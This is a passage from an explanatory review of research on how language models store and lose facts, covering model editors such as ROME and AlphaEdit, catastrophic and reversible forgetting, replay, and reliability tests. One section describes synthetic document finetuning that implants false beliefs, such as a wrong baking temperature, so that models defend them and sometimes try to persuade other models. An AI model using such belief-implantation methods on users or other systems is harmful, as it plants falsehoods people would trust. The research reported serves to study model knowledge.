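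The model gave the missing reverse facts correctly 94 to 99 per cent of the time. It also correctly answered 79 to 94 per cent of questions that combined two relations in ways it hadn't seen. When the researchers plotted its hidden states for one relation, the people appeared in a ring, in seating order. The model had evidently learned the seating plans as well as the separate facts.

Nishi and colleagues then used editors to give one person a false neighbour, who actually sat one to four places from the true one. The table shows how many percentage points the model's accuracy fell on seating facts that the editor had neither edited nor tried to protect.

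| Editor | 1 place away | 2 places | 3 places | 4 places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 1.8 | 67.0 | 76.1 | 77.9 |
| MEMIT | 1.2 | 51.9 | 64.0 | 70.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.9 | 47.5 | 59.6 | 66.1 |
| PMET | 1.0 | 43.4 | 44.3 | 52.7 |

Editing a single false fact into the model could destroy most of what it knew. The damage rose sharply from one place to two, then grew more slowly. Accuracy fell by about 22 points on average even when ROME replaced a wrong answer with the right one.

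To measure what happened inside the model, the researchers listed the distances between the hidden states for every pair of people, in a table D, and calculated

R = ‖D_after − D_before‖ / ‖D_before‖

For ROME, R rose from 1.8 at one place to 21.9 at two, 26.2 at three and 27.9 at four. Plots of the hidden states showed the ring breaking up, which Nishi and colleagues call representation shattering. Across corrective edits, R accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in lost accuracy.

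The interference term can explain much of this. Neighbours on the ring have similar hidden states, so replacing a person with the next one takes only a small δ, while replacing them with someone further away takes a larger one. Every other fact shifts in proportion to δ, so distance on the ring helps determine the size of the disturbance.

It is less clear whether the ring also spreads the disturbance. The three seating plans were random and independent, so a false neighbour at the first table implies nothing about the third. Yet after ROME edits at a distance of four places, accuracy fell by 77.9 points at both the edited table and the untouched one. Crowding is a likely reason, because the model had only 24 numbers in each hidden state to represent 2,048 people. Random directions in 24 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.2, ten times the figure in the worked example. Repeating the experiment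 with much longer hidden states would show how much of the damage came from crowding.

Nishi and colleagues also looked for shattering in pretrained models. Llama 3 8B's representations of the months form a ring, and they used MEMIT to insert 36 false statements about which month comes eight, nine or ten months after a given month. The further the false month was from the true one, the more the ring broke up and the worse the model did on a general reasoning test. The number of edits was the same each time, so it can't explain the trend. Mamba 2.8B, which has a different architecture, also showed more distortion at greater distances.

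Those edits all changed one tightly organised set of facts. An experiment on cities is closer to ordinary editing. The researchers edited GPT-2 XL to place each of 25 European cities in a false country, either the one nearest to the true country in the model's hidden states or the one furthest from it. Edits to the furthest country caused only 15 per cent more distortion on average than edits to the nearest. Distance from the old answer seems to matter much less for facts like these than for positions on a ring.

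### Can an edit leave everything else alone?

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification*, argue that editors like ROME and MEMIT cannot isolate their target even in principle. (This is a different team from the one that studied surface compliance.) Both editors find their new weights by least squares, which means minimising a sum of squared errors. The change they make has the form UVᵀ, so the output for another fact's key z changes by

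U(Vᵀz)

and the length of this change is at most ‖U‖ × ‖Vᵀz‖. With ROME, Vᵀz is the top of the fraction that defines Hu's overlap p. So far, this is the interference term in another notation.

Gu and colleagues add the claim that no solution can meet both goals. An optimiser stops where the pull towards the new answer and the pull towards preserving old answers cancel out. The first pull acts along the edited key and the second along the protected keys. They argue that the two can cancel only if all these keys lie along a single line, which almost never happens in a space of thousands of dimensions.

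But the pulls don't have to cancel, because both can be zero. Suppose the edited key is (1, 0.5), the protected key is (0, 1), and we add the table δuᵀ to the weights, with u = (1, 0). The dot product of u with the edited key is 1, so that key's output changes by δ, while its dot product with the protected key is 0, so that key's output stays the same. Such a u exists whenever the edited key isn't a linear combination of the protected ones. The argument for impossibility also uses a preservation pull that is zero only if the protected facts produce no output, but the aim is to keep their output unchanged.

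Protecting one fact from an edit can make the edit disturb others more. Suppose the edited key is (0.1, 1) instead, almost the same as the protected key. Then u has to be (10, 0), and a third fact with the key (1, 0) shifts by ten times δ. An editor can protect a limited list of facts exactly, but the more closely their keys match the edited one, the more the edit changes facts that aren't on the list.

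Gu and colleagues tested the conflict between editing one fact and preserving others by adding a penalty to ROME for disturbing five randomly chosen subjects. When they gave the penalty more than a slight weight, ROME failed to reach a solution within 1,000 steps, although it normally needs about 25. Keys in these models have more than 10,000 dimensions, so a solution that leaves five of them undisturbed should exist. The failure shows that ROME's procedure is poorly suited to meeting both goals at once.

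They also found that successive edits tend to get larger. An editor calculates each change from a model that earlier edits have already altered, so any growth in the model's internal values carries over into the next edit. In MEMIT and AlphaEdit, the vectors in V grew steadily longer with successive edits. Capping the size of each change slowed this growth but did not stop it. The worked example, which assumed 1,000 edits of the same size, is therefore optimistic for these methods.

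### Damage that standard scores miss

Specificity tests often check only the first token of an answer, so they can miss damage that appears later in the sentence. In one of Gu and colleagues' examples, an edit that made a model say the basketball player Klay Thompson had changed teams got a perfect specificity score. But when asked about Thompson's teammate Stephen Curry, the edited model falsely wrote that Curry had won a championship with the Toronto Raptors.

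The researchers looked for such damage by asking about each edited fact in six wordings and sampling five answers to each. They measured how much the answers varied within a wording and between wordings, and took the average as the model's uncertainty. This uncertainty rose after editing by 12 to 86 per cent in every combination of model, dataset and least-squares editor.

This rise is weak evidence of interference between facts. The questions concern the edited fact, so they mainly test how well the edit holds. Uncertainty also rose by 16 to 79 per cent with IKE, a comparison method that supplies the new fact in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. Some of the increase must therefore come from giving a model information that conflicts with what it has learned, whether that information is in the prompt or the weights.

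A smaller test measures the effect on other facts more directly. Gu and colleagues had people score answers to 20 edited questions and related ones on a scale from 0 to 5. On one set of related questions, the average score fell with all three editing methods, from 3.60 to 2.90 with AlphaEdit, from 3.70 to 2.75 with MEMIT and from 2.50 to 2.05 with ROME. Twenty questions are too few to rank the methods.

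### AlphaEdit and the null space

AlphaEdit applies the idea behind the vector u to a large collection of old facts. Let the columns of K₀ be keys that the editor should leave alone. AlphaEdit builds a matrix P that removes from any list of numbers the part lying in directions that K₀ uses. What remains lies in the null space, the set of directions at right angles to every key in K₀. The editor then multiplies its planned change Δ by P before adding it to the weights. Because PK₀ = 0, the old outputs stay the same:

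(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ + ΔPK₀ = WK₀

In the small example above, P would turn the edited key (1, 0.5) into (1, 0), the same u that left the protected key's output unchanged.

The guarantee is exact for the keys in K₀, but keys from a large sample of text use nearly every direction at least slightly. An exact null space would then be tiny and leave almost no room for new facts. An editing method can make room by treating rarely used directions as unused, but the guarantee is then no longer exact.

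Gu and colleagues report matrix ranks between 14,293 and 14,326 for five layers of Llama 3 8B, where keys have 14,336 dimensions. (A matrix's rank is the number of independent directions it preserves.) However, they attribute these ranks to two different matrices. If the ranks describe P, AlphaEdit can write in almost every direction and fully protects only the other 10 to 43. If they describe K₀K₀ᵀ, the old keys use almost every direction and AlphaEdit has only 10 to 43 left for new facts. Gu and colleagues draw the first conclusion in the main text and argue for the second in an appendix. The first fits better with AlphaEdit's ability to store thousands of new facts. On that reading, the projection protects very little, and AlphaEdit's advantage over other editors must come partly from something else, such as the smaller cap it sets on each change.

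### Collapse after a series of edits

In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) compared AlphaEdit with other editors over long series of edits. They let each model write its answers freely and had another model judge whether the answers were right in meaning. The table shows their results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason in writing before it answers. The last column covers questions whose answers follow from the edited facts.

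| Method | Edited question | Reworded question | Unrelated question | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 3.0 | 3.0 | 15.5 | 4.4 |
| ROME, one edit | 36.0 | 42.0 | 3.0 | 18.0 |
| ROME, series | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit, one edit | 43.0 | 24.0 | 13.5 | 8.9 |
| AlphaEdit, series | 46.0 | 35.0 | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| SCR, one edit | 85.0 | 84.0 | 15.5 | 41.9 |
| SCR, series | 90.0 | 90.0 | 15.5 | 45.3 |

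The unedited model's baseline score on the unrelated questions was only 15.5. After a series of ROME edits, the model could answer almost nothing. With AlphaEdit, the model still worked and retained nearly half of the new facts, but its score on the unrelated questions fell by about half.

The same contrast appeared in reasoning. After 10 ROME edits, the model's average accuracy on mathematics problems had fallen by about 3 points, and after 100 it was close to zero. With MEND, an editor that uses a second network to calculate the changes, accuracy was zero after only 10 edits. With AlphaEdit, accuracy was nearly unchanged after 100 edits, which fits poorly with Ren and colleagues' overall conclusion that editing the weights consistently damages a model's core abilities.

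SCR, the retrieval baseline, stores each new fact as text outside the model, finds the relevant facts for each question and adds them to the prompt. It did better than every method that changes weights in all the conditions with simple facts, and in nearly all those with more complicated events. Answers take longer because the model has to read more text. GRACE, another method that leaves the original weights alone, also kept the score on unrelated questions at 15.5. But it stores hidden states instead of text, and it scored only 3.0 on reworded questions, so leaving the weights alone protects old facts but isn't enough to make new ones usable.

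### Are quiet directions to blame?

Ren and colleagues explain the collapse by what they call fragile directions. Across many inputs, hidden states vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. Let σ_k measure the variation in direction k over n inputs, and let c_k be the change that an edit causes in that direction. They define the relative change as

R_k = √n |c_k| / σ_k

In layer 30 of Llama 3.1 8B, the most variable direction varies more than 100 million times as much as the least variable one. An edit that moves both equally therefore causes a much larger relative change in the less variable direction. The researchers suggest that edits overwhelm the directions that vary little, and that the distortion then spreads through later layers.

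A large relative change in a direction matters only if later layers use that direction, and Ren and colleagues don't claim that later layers do. Their averages also depend heavily on a single extreme value. After one ROME edit, R_k in layer 5 averaged 339 over 4,096 directions, but one direction had a value of 1.38 million. Without it, the average would have been below 4.

The measurements don't match which editors cause collapse either. In Llama 3.1 8B, a single edit with ROME or AlphaEdit gave an R_k above 1 in nearly all 4,096 directions of the measured layers. A single MEND edit did so in only 1 to 14 directions, depending on the layer. Yet over a series of edits, ROME and MEND caused collapse and AlphaEdit did not. If quiet directions were the main cause, AlphaEdit should have caused collapse as ROME did, and MEND should have held up best.

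Changes in the busiest directions match the results better. Ren and colleagues scored how well the ten busiest directions in layer 30 kept their original orientation, with 1 meaning no change. With ROME, the score was 0.97 after 10 edits, 0.27 after 20 and 0.005 after 100. With AlphaEdit, it was still 0.97 after 1,000. These directions carry most of the variation in the hidden state, so their loss is a more plausible sign of general failure. It may still be a symptom rather than the cause, and the researchers call their theory a falsifiable hypothesis.

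### Claims of a million edits

Some newer editors reportedly handle many more edits. The UltraEdit paper claims that its method can make up to a million. Independent tests have used far fewer and give reason for caution. In the surface-compliance study described earlier, after only 1,000 edits with UltraEdit, the model chose the new answers from a list barely more often than the unedited model did.

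Edits that have little effect also cause little interference. By Hu's formula, halving every δ halves the disturbance to all other facts, but it also leaves each new fact half written. A claim about how many edits a method can handle therefore means little without strict scores for both the new facts and the old ones, measured on the same model. AlphaEdit has been through more of these tests than UltraEdit. It stores many new facts and preserves reasoning, but it still damages unrelated facts.

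### Fragile facts or faulty editors?

The editing method explains most of the collapse. Each model starts with the same facts in the same weights, whichever editor is used. AlphaEdit also makes lasting changes to the weights, but it did not ruin the model as ROME did, so the facts are not so fragile that any lasting change destroys them. ROME also does not account for its own earlier edits, because it keeps using the C it estimated from the original model. An editor given all the new facts in advance could fit them together and avoid much of the interference between them.

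A better editing method can't remove all of this disturbance. The edits to politicians' positions showed that changing one fact at a person's name disturbs others about the same person, because they share almost the same key. Where facts form a ring or a map, the model can infer some of them from the rest, and a false entry conflicts with the structure behind those inferences. Nishi and colleagues' results for months suggest that editing can damage the whole structure. Their results for cities are much weaker evidence that ordinary facts depend on one another in this way.

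Interference is weak evidence about whether facts are fragile, because Hu's formula, like ROME's for a single edit, gives the same shift regardless of how the weights store the fact. To test for fragility, researchers would have to compare edits with random changes of the same total size. If the random changes did little harm, as rounding the weights to 8 bits did in Allen-Zhu and Li's models, the damage from editing would come from the direction of the changes, not from a general weakness in how the model stores facts.

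## Further training: forgetting, recovery and implanted facts

Model-editing methods change a few matrices, whereas ordinary training can change every weight. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described how a neural network can forget one set of items when it learns another. They called this catastrophic interference, and many researchers now call it catastrophic forgetting. Each training step adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the current examples, so earlier examples are unprotected unless developers mix them in.

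This problem also arises during pretraining, because language models train on texts in sequence. A model can forget a fact from one passage while training on other texts, before the fact is mentioned again.

### Gaining and losing facts during pretraining

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) measured what happens between mentions of a fact. They resumed the pretraining of partly trained OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and added passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars led by someone called Zorgon. Some passages appeared ten times, 100 steps apart, either in identical words or reworded each time. After every step, the researchers measured the log-probability of the right ending for three kinds of test sentence: sentences copied from the passage, rewordings of them, and sentences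 that combined several of its statements.

Each appearance raised the log-probability within a few steps, and it then sank until the next one. The model learned a fact by accumulating these small gains faster than it lost them. If R is the share of the total gain that remains, its fall between step t₁ and step t₂ after the last peak was roughly

a × log(t₂/t₁)

where a is larger when forgetting is faster. By this formula, the model loses as much between steps 100 and 200 as between steps 1,000 and 2,000.

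Identical repetition produced larger gains at first than varied repetition, even on reworded test sentences, but the model usually lost them faster. In a 7-billion-parameter model that had already read 500 billion tokens, a was 0.25 for reworded sentences after identical repetition and 0.23 after varied repetition. Across three stages of pretraining and three kinds of test sentence, varied wording gave a lower a in seven of nine comparisons. The other two, a tie and a reversal, both came from the latest stage. Varied wording therefore seems to slow forgetting slightly, but not in every case.

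Chang and colleagues propose that each fact has a learnability threshold, the longest interval between mentions at which a model can still learn it. If the mentions are further apart, the gain from each one disappears before the next, and the model never learns the fact, however long pretraining lasts. Marie Curie's discoveries would easily be mentioned often enough, but an obscure chemist's might not be. The researchers estimated the threshold by extrapolating from fitted lines, and they expect it to differ between kinds of fact. It also depends on the training settings. When they used batches one-sixteenth the usual size, the estimated threshold was dozens of times shorter.

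The larger model gained more from each appearance of a fact, but models gained no more late in pretraining than they did earlier. Chang and colleagues suggest that models know more after reading more text because more facts appear often enough to accumulate, not because the models get better at learning facts.

### One new fact after another

Developers who update a finished model may want to add a fact without retraining it on all the old ones. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, tested this by training Qwen3-4B on twenty invented facts, one at a time. One was that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. For each fact, the researchers trained a small adapter and merged it into the weights before starting on the next.

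They compared two kinds of training text. Repeated training used the same statement in two fixed formats. Varied training used 24 examples, made up of rewordings of the fact, questions about it with answers, consequences of it, and contrasts with common knowledge. The test questions were new in both cases. Some asked for the fact itself, and others required the model to use it, such as by working out whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. A strict score required the right conclusion, while a lenient score also accepted answers that only stated the relevant fact.

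Immediately after repeated training on one fact, the lenient score was 26 to 28 percentage points above the strict one, so the models could often state a fact that they couldn't apply. Varied training cut the gap to 3 or 4 points. Repeating the statement for eight times as many steps didn't consistently improve results on questions that required using the fact. But training on 24 differently worded recall questions and restatements, with no worked applications, cut the gap from 27.4 to 5.4 points. Practice in applying the fact can't explain that improvement, so it is clearer evidence for the value of varied wording than Zhang, Li and Wu's experiment with implied facts.

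After training on all twenty facts, the model correctly answered 1 per cent of questions about the first nineteen if the training used repeated statements of each fact, and 46 per cent if it used varied examples. With a second set of invented facts, the figures were 2.9 and 36.8 per cent.

O'Neill and colleagues tested whether varied training makes a fact more durable. They trained a model on one fact and then on ten more, changing the training text for the first fact and for the later ones independently. The table shows the percentage of questions about the first fact that the model still answered correctly at the end.

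| Training text for the first fact | Ten later facts repeated | Ten later facts varied |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated | 9.0 | 47.8 |
| Varied | 7.8 | 44.2 |

In this experiment, training on varied examples made a fact easier for the model to use and less likely to make it forget facts it had learned earlier. The varied examples made no clear difference to whether the model kept that fact when it learned later ones.

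The size of the updates may explain part of this. Twenty-four steps on one sentence move the weights further than 24 steps on varied examples, because the steps on one sentence all push in the same direction. O'Neill and colleagues did not control for this difference. An experiment that moved the weights equally far in both cases would show whether varied text protects old facts in any other way.

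Distillation led to lower retention than the 46 per cent from direct training on varied examples. In distillation, the student model learns to imitate the predictions of a copy that can see the fact in its prompt. The student retained 13 per cent when it trained on answers that the copy had written. When the student wrote the answers and the copy supplied the predictions for each word, the student retained 27 or 31 per cent, depending on how the researchers measured the mismatch between the two models' predictions.

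They also tried to reduce interference between adapters with O-LoRA, a method that penalises a new adapter for reading from the same directions of the hidden state as earlier ones. It cut the average overlap from 0.0076 to 0.0029, on a scale where 1 means identical, but the strict score on questions that required using earlier facts rose only from 44.4 to 46.7 per cent. There was little overlap to remove, since the same number of random directions would overlap by about 0.006 in a model whose hidden states have 2,560 numbers, as Qwen3-4B's do. Reducing overlap between adapters also doesn't prevent overlap between a new adapter and the hidden states that old facts produce, which is what causes interference according to Hu and colleagues' formula for successive edits.

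### New facts in old answers

A model that has lost one fact often answers with another. When O'Neill and colleagues trained repeatedly on new facts, there were 54 cases in which the model got every question about an earlier fact wrong. In those cases, 69 per cent of the wrong answers contained material from a fact learned later, even though the questions had nothing to do with that fact.

*How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) calls this spread "priming" and studies it with the Outlandish collection of 1,320 short texts. After learning one of the texts, a model applied the new information in unrelated contexts. The probability the model gave the text's key words before learning it predicted how strong the effect would be. Adding intermediate text to the training material or discarding part of the weight update reduced priming by 50 to 95 per cent, and the model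 still learned the new text. Much of the spread therefore comes from how the update is made and isn't needed to learn the fact.

If language models work like Kohonen's memory, they should confuse items with similar keys the most, unless learning moves those keys apart. Kolling, Vo and Toneva (2025) looked for such movement in six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters in *Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning*. They repeated a pair of tokens in the prompt until the model reliably predicted the second token from the first, then measured how the similarity between the two tokens' hidden states had changed.

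Whether two states moved closer together or further apart depended on their initial cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way. Pairs that started below about 0.5 moved closer together. Those between 0.55 and 0.75 moved apart once the model had settled on the right answer, and more similar pairs changed little on average. This pattern matches the non-monotonic plasticity hypothesis from neuroscience, which holds that the brain mainly separates memories of moderate similarity. However, when many other words in the vocabulary competed with the second token, even the most similar pairs moved apart.

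This experiment changed no weights. It examined how a model rearranges hidden states while reading, so it only suggests what training might do to stored facts. Kolling and colleagues also measured the final layer, where a token's state largely encodes the model's prediction of the next token. Some of the separation may therefore come from the model predicting two different words.

### Hidden or erased?

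A model that answers a question wrongly after further training may still have the fact in its weights. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They pretrained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 10 per cent.

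The researchers then briefly retrained the model on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. If the model had lost the facts about the second half, retraining on questions about the first half could not have restored them. Accuracy on the second half returned to nearly 100 per cent when the model was retrained after the first 150 steps of training on the new people, and to 96 per cent when it was retrained at the end of that training. Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. They argue that the model kept its knowledge but lost task alignment, the ability to apply that knowledge to the task.

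*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* explains how a model can lose access to thousands of facts at once and keep them all. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) start from an associative memory in which every key has a part in common with the others:

k = √α μ + √(1 − α) e

Here μ is the same for every fact, e is a random direction that belongs to one fact, and α sets how much the keys share. Questions about people's employers, for instance, share most of their wording and differ in the name. Any two keys then overlap by about α. When training on new facts changes the weights, the hidden state h of an old fact therefore moves by roughly

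Δh = −α × (average error signal of the new facts)

times the size of the step. The old fact itself doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so every old hidden state moves in the same direction by the same amount.

This shared movement is large only if the errors on the new facts push the model in the same direction. Palit and colleagues split the possible answers into two halves and taught the model old facts with answers from both. They then trained it on new facts whose answers all came from the second half. Every error signal pushed the model towards that half, and it stopped giving answers from the first. When the new answers came from both halves, the pushes largely cancelled out and recall of the old facts declined only slowly.

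Suppose the right answer to an old question has a logit of 9, the next-best answer in the first half has 6, and the best answer in the second half has 5. A shared shift that adds 5 to every logit in the second half raises the best answer there to 10, so the model gets the question wrong. But the right answer still leads the first half by 3, and the model would answer correctly again if the shift were removed.

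In their experiments, the shift partly went away, although the model never saw the old facts again. Transformers rescale each hidden state to a standard length, a step called normalisation. If the part that identifies a fact has length 1 and the shift, at right angles to it, grows to length 3, rescaling the whole to length 1 shrinks the identifying part to 0.32. This does no harm while the new facts' identifying parts still lead to wrong answers. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, weakening those parts hurts its answers, so further training shrinks the shift and the model starts recalling the old facts again. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each fact accumulate and cause a slower decline that does not reverse.

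Palit and colleagues confirmed the account in a transformer trained on invented biographies. Subtracting the average change in the old facts' logits removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. Changing the learning rate and batch size shifted the step at which the collapse reached its lowest point by a factor of three, but accuracy on the new facts was always nearly the same at that point. This is expected if learning the new facts ends the collapse.

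The researchers then tested a pretrained model, OLMo 2 1B, on real facts it already knew. When they trained it on invented people with random employers and cities, recall of the old facts fell, recovered and then slowly declined again. When they trained it on real products and their manufacturers, recall fell and never recovered. They think this is because a product's type is a clue to its maker, so the shared shift keeps helping the model with the new facts and training never removes it. For both kinds of new fact, removing the single strongest direction from the update to each weight matrix restored most of the lost recall, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The explanation for why recall didn't recover during training on products is less certain than the finding that removing a direction restores it, because the two sets of new facts also differed in other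 ways and the researchers tested only one small model.

In the earlier example of 1,000 edits, shifts in a common direction disrupt more answers than shifts in random directions, but these results show that the common shifts can be easier to reverse. They move all the old facts together, so one subtraction can undo them. That doesn't work for small, unrelated shifts, because the damage they leave has no common direction to remove.

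O'Neill and colleagues also found traces of lost facts. In the 54 cases where the model failed every question, the log-probability of a sentence stating the fact kept a median of 69 per cent of its original gain. At that level, a sentence that training had made a million times more likely would still be about 14,000 times more likely than before training. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is weaker than a recovered answer. Training on any odd statements might make other odd statements in the same style more likely, and a comparison with invented facts that the model never learned would show the size of this effect.

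General damage to the model explains some of the failures but probably not most of them. After twenty rounds of varied training, its score on a short test of mathematics, general knowledge and instruction-following had dropped from 81.0 to 62.3 per cent. Yet when the researchers put the learned facts in the prompt, it answered 77.4 per cent of the questions that required using them, compared with about 46 per cent when it relied on its weights alone.

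Researchers observed reversible forgetting in neural networks before they studied it in language models. Palit and colleagues cite work from the 1980s and 1990s in which training small networks on unrelated associations restored forgotten ones. Researchers have also recovered facts that developers had tried to delete from language models, by reading the models' hidden states or rewording the question.

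### Learning without losing

The most reliable protection against forgetting is replay, which means continuing to train the model on its old material. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, the model's accuracy on questions about the original people was 11 per cent without protection. Mixing in a fifth of the old questions raised this to 77 per cent. Freezing the embeddings and lowest layers, which needs no old data, raised it to 44 per cent at best.

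Developers often no longer have the old data, but a language model can generate text that resembles it. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, let models write freely before further training, then minimised

error on new text + λ × change in predictions on the self-written text

where λ sets the strength of the protection. When they taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct a language for designing computer chips, this almost completely prevented the usual drop in its scores on science and general knowledge. In another experiment, training an adapter instead of the whole model made it learn less and forget more, so small updates are not a reliable safeguard.

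Self-written text raised accuracy on the original people only from 11 to 19 per cent in Zheng and colleagues' experiment. Fewer than a fifth of the generated questions and answers passed checks for format, duplicates and a match with the real data. Zheng and colleagues used an older method than Marek and colleagues. They also tested whether the model could reproduce birthdays and employers exactly, while Marek and colleagues measured broad abilities and the prediction of ordinary text. A model's own writing may protect what it mentions often better than what it mentions rarely.

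Replay also can't add capacity to a model. Marek and colleagues compared two small models of the same size, one pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on 17,000. With replay, the first learned Spanish without getting worse at English. The second got worse at English whenever it improved at Spanish, whatever the value of λ. The researchers attribute this to the second model having little capacity left in its weights. Some commercial models are trained on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter, so the same limit may apply to them.

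### Implanting a fact with thousands of documents

The experiments so far test whether a model keeps what it has learned. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) test how far a false fact can replace a true one. They wrote a detailed description of a world in which, for example, bakers bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. Another model turned the description into about 40,000 varied documents, including news articles and textbook passages, all written as if the false fact were true. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents mixed with an equal amount of ordinary web text, a method called synthetic document finetuning. They included the web text and put a special tag on each synthetic document because, without these measures, the model brought up the implanted fact in answers to unrelated questions.

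The researchers compared this method with a persuasive prompt and with AlphaEdit. To test whether models applied the fact more generally, they set tasks that depended on it without mentioning it. A model that had learned the cake fact might have to program a smart oven, describe safety rules for a bakery kitchen, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Both the documents and the prompt usually produced answers consistent with the false fact. AlphaEdit often implanted one aspect of the fact but did not produce a consistent set of answers.

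The researchers tested robustness in three ways. They told the model that its training had included something false and asked it to reason from first principles, asked it to find the error in a passage that assumed the false fact, and had another model argue against it for four turns. Prompted models often gave way, while models trained on documents mostly held their position and sometimes tried to persuade the opposing model. Letting Qwen3-32B reason for up to 1,200 tokens also had almost no effect on six implanted facts. By contrast, Cao and colleagues found that a brief analysis usually restored the positions that a ROME edit had reversed.

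The comparison with AlphaEdit is between whole methods, which used different inputs. AlphaEdit received a list of one-sentence claims, while the other method used tens of thousands of documents that explained background and consequences. But Slocum and colleagues also trained models on paraphrases of the original description, and those models generalised less well. They conclude that the diversity of the documents is a main reason for the method's success. The results therefore strengthen the case that edits fail to spread because of how editing methods write them into a model's weights, not because the weights can't hold a false fact in usable form.

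As with the politicians' positions, the results do not show whether the model stores the fact as a single item or as many consistent associations about oven settings, burns and cooking times. Separate associations are less likely because the model succeeds on estimates several steps removed from the fact, though the training documents may have covered some of those steps.

Slocum and colleagues used probes to test whether implanted facts resemble genuine knowledge inside the model. A standard truth probe, trained on general knowledge, usually classified the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false. For a harder test, they planted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained probes to separate true from false statements on all but one of 60 topics, including the other planted falsehoods, and tested them on the remaining topic. The results depended on how plausible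 the claim was.

| Kind of false claim | Example | Result of the harder probe |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS, a group of states | Missed every one |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf league | Missed three of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Detected |
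| Plain contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Detected |

The model may still accept a claim that the probe detects. The probe seemed to rely partly on how normal or surprising a statement was, and the synthetic documents contained more words that express surprise than ordinary web text did. For the plainly false claims, however, the model's behaviour was consistent with the probe's results. The model that had been taught the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it.

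A later experiment trained models to treat an implanted claim as true only when a special block of text in the prompt stated it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that these models defended the claims better than an ordinary prompted model, but gave way to sustained argument more than models trained on one fact without that condition. The prompt-dependent models learned from 200 to 500 documents per fact and the single-fact models from 10,000, so the amount of text may explain some of the difference.

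### Durable and fragile facts in one model

A fact that holds up in an argument will not necessarily survive more training. Slocum and colleagues argued with their models but did not train them further. O'Neill and colleagues did, and found that facts taught through varied examples were lost about as often as facts taught by repetition. However, they used only 24 examples per fact, far fewer than Slocum and colleagues' 40,000 documents, and Chang and colleagues found slightly slower forgetting after varied wording. For now, the evidence that varied exposure makes facts more usable is much stronger than the evidence that it protects them from later training.

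One model can hold both durable and fragile facts. According to Chang and colleagues, frequent mentions keep some facts well above the level needed for a correct answer, while others fade between mentions. An implanted fact that fits what else the model has learned can pass every test, but one that contradicts basic physics may fail as soon as a user asks the model to criticize it.

Fragility also depends on what the model learns next. After the same pretraining, Palit and colleagues' transformer perfectly recalled the old facts with answers from either half of the answer list. When it then learned new facts whose answers all came from the second half, it temporarily lost many old facts from the first half and kept most from the second. The list was split at random, so drawing the new answers from the first half should have had the opposite effect.

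## Reliability in use: what each reading predicts and what is observed

Someone who asks a language model for a fact usually can't inspect its weights or training text, so they need other grounds for trusting the answer. The two readings predict different things about when a model will be right. Results on the predictions they share, listed in the last column of the table, can't show which reading is right.

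| Situation | Stable-representation reading | Statistical-coordination reading | Shared prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare facts | The model lacks many, but can use those it has in any form | The model recalls them mainly in wordings close to the training text | Accuracy is lower than for common facts |
| Reworded questions | The answer stays the same, even when it is wrong | The answer often changes, especially for unusual wordings | An answer that barely leads its rival can change |
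| Updates after release | One change reaches all wordings and the facts that follow from it | A change works mainly for wordings like those used to make it | A crude update can fail |
| Confidence | High when the model holds the fact | High when the names and words are familiar | A model trained only to predict text guesses at facts it never saw |
| Spread of errors | To questions whose answers depend on the fact | To facts with similar names or wording | Facts with similar keys interfere |
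| Reading hidden states | One read-out works for all wordings and exposes wrong answers | A read-out works mainly on questions like its training examples | A probe does better than guessing |

Earlier experiments provide evidence on two of these rows. GPT-4.1's results change when questions are reworded, which fits the statistical-coordination reading better. Probes can find correct answers that a model doesn't write, but superficial changes to the input easily disrupt them. A developer could therefore use a probe to flag doubtful answers to familiar kinds of question, but shouldn't count on it for new kinds.

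### Rare facts

Both readings predict that models will be less reliable on rare facts, and this has held up for years. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) found that models answered a question more accurately when more training documents mentioned the names in both the question and its answer. This was true even of a model with 176 billion parameters. The paper estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with little support in the training text.

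Current models still miss many facts. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, asks them questions on more than 40 topics, which they must answer without search or other tools. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports that when the test launched in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. The next version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, dropped questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on this version, 68 per cent. The accompanying paper, also called *AA-Omniscience* (2025), explains that the test keeps only questions that challenge the leading models, so Fable 5.1 would presumably score higher on the facts people ask about most.

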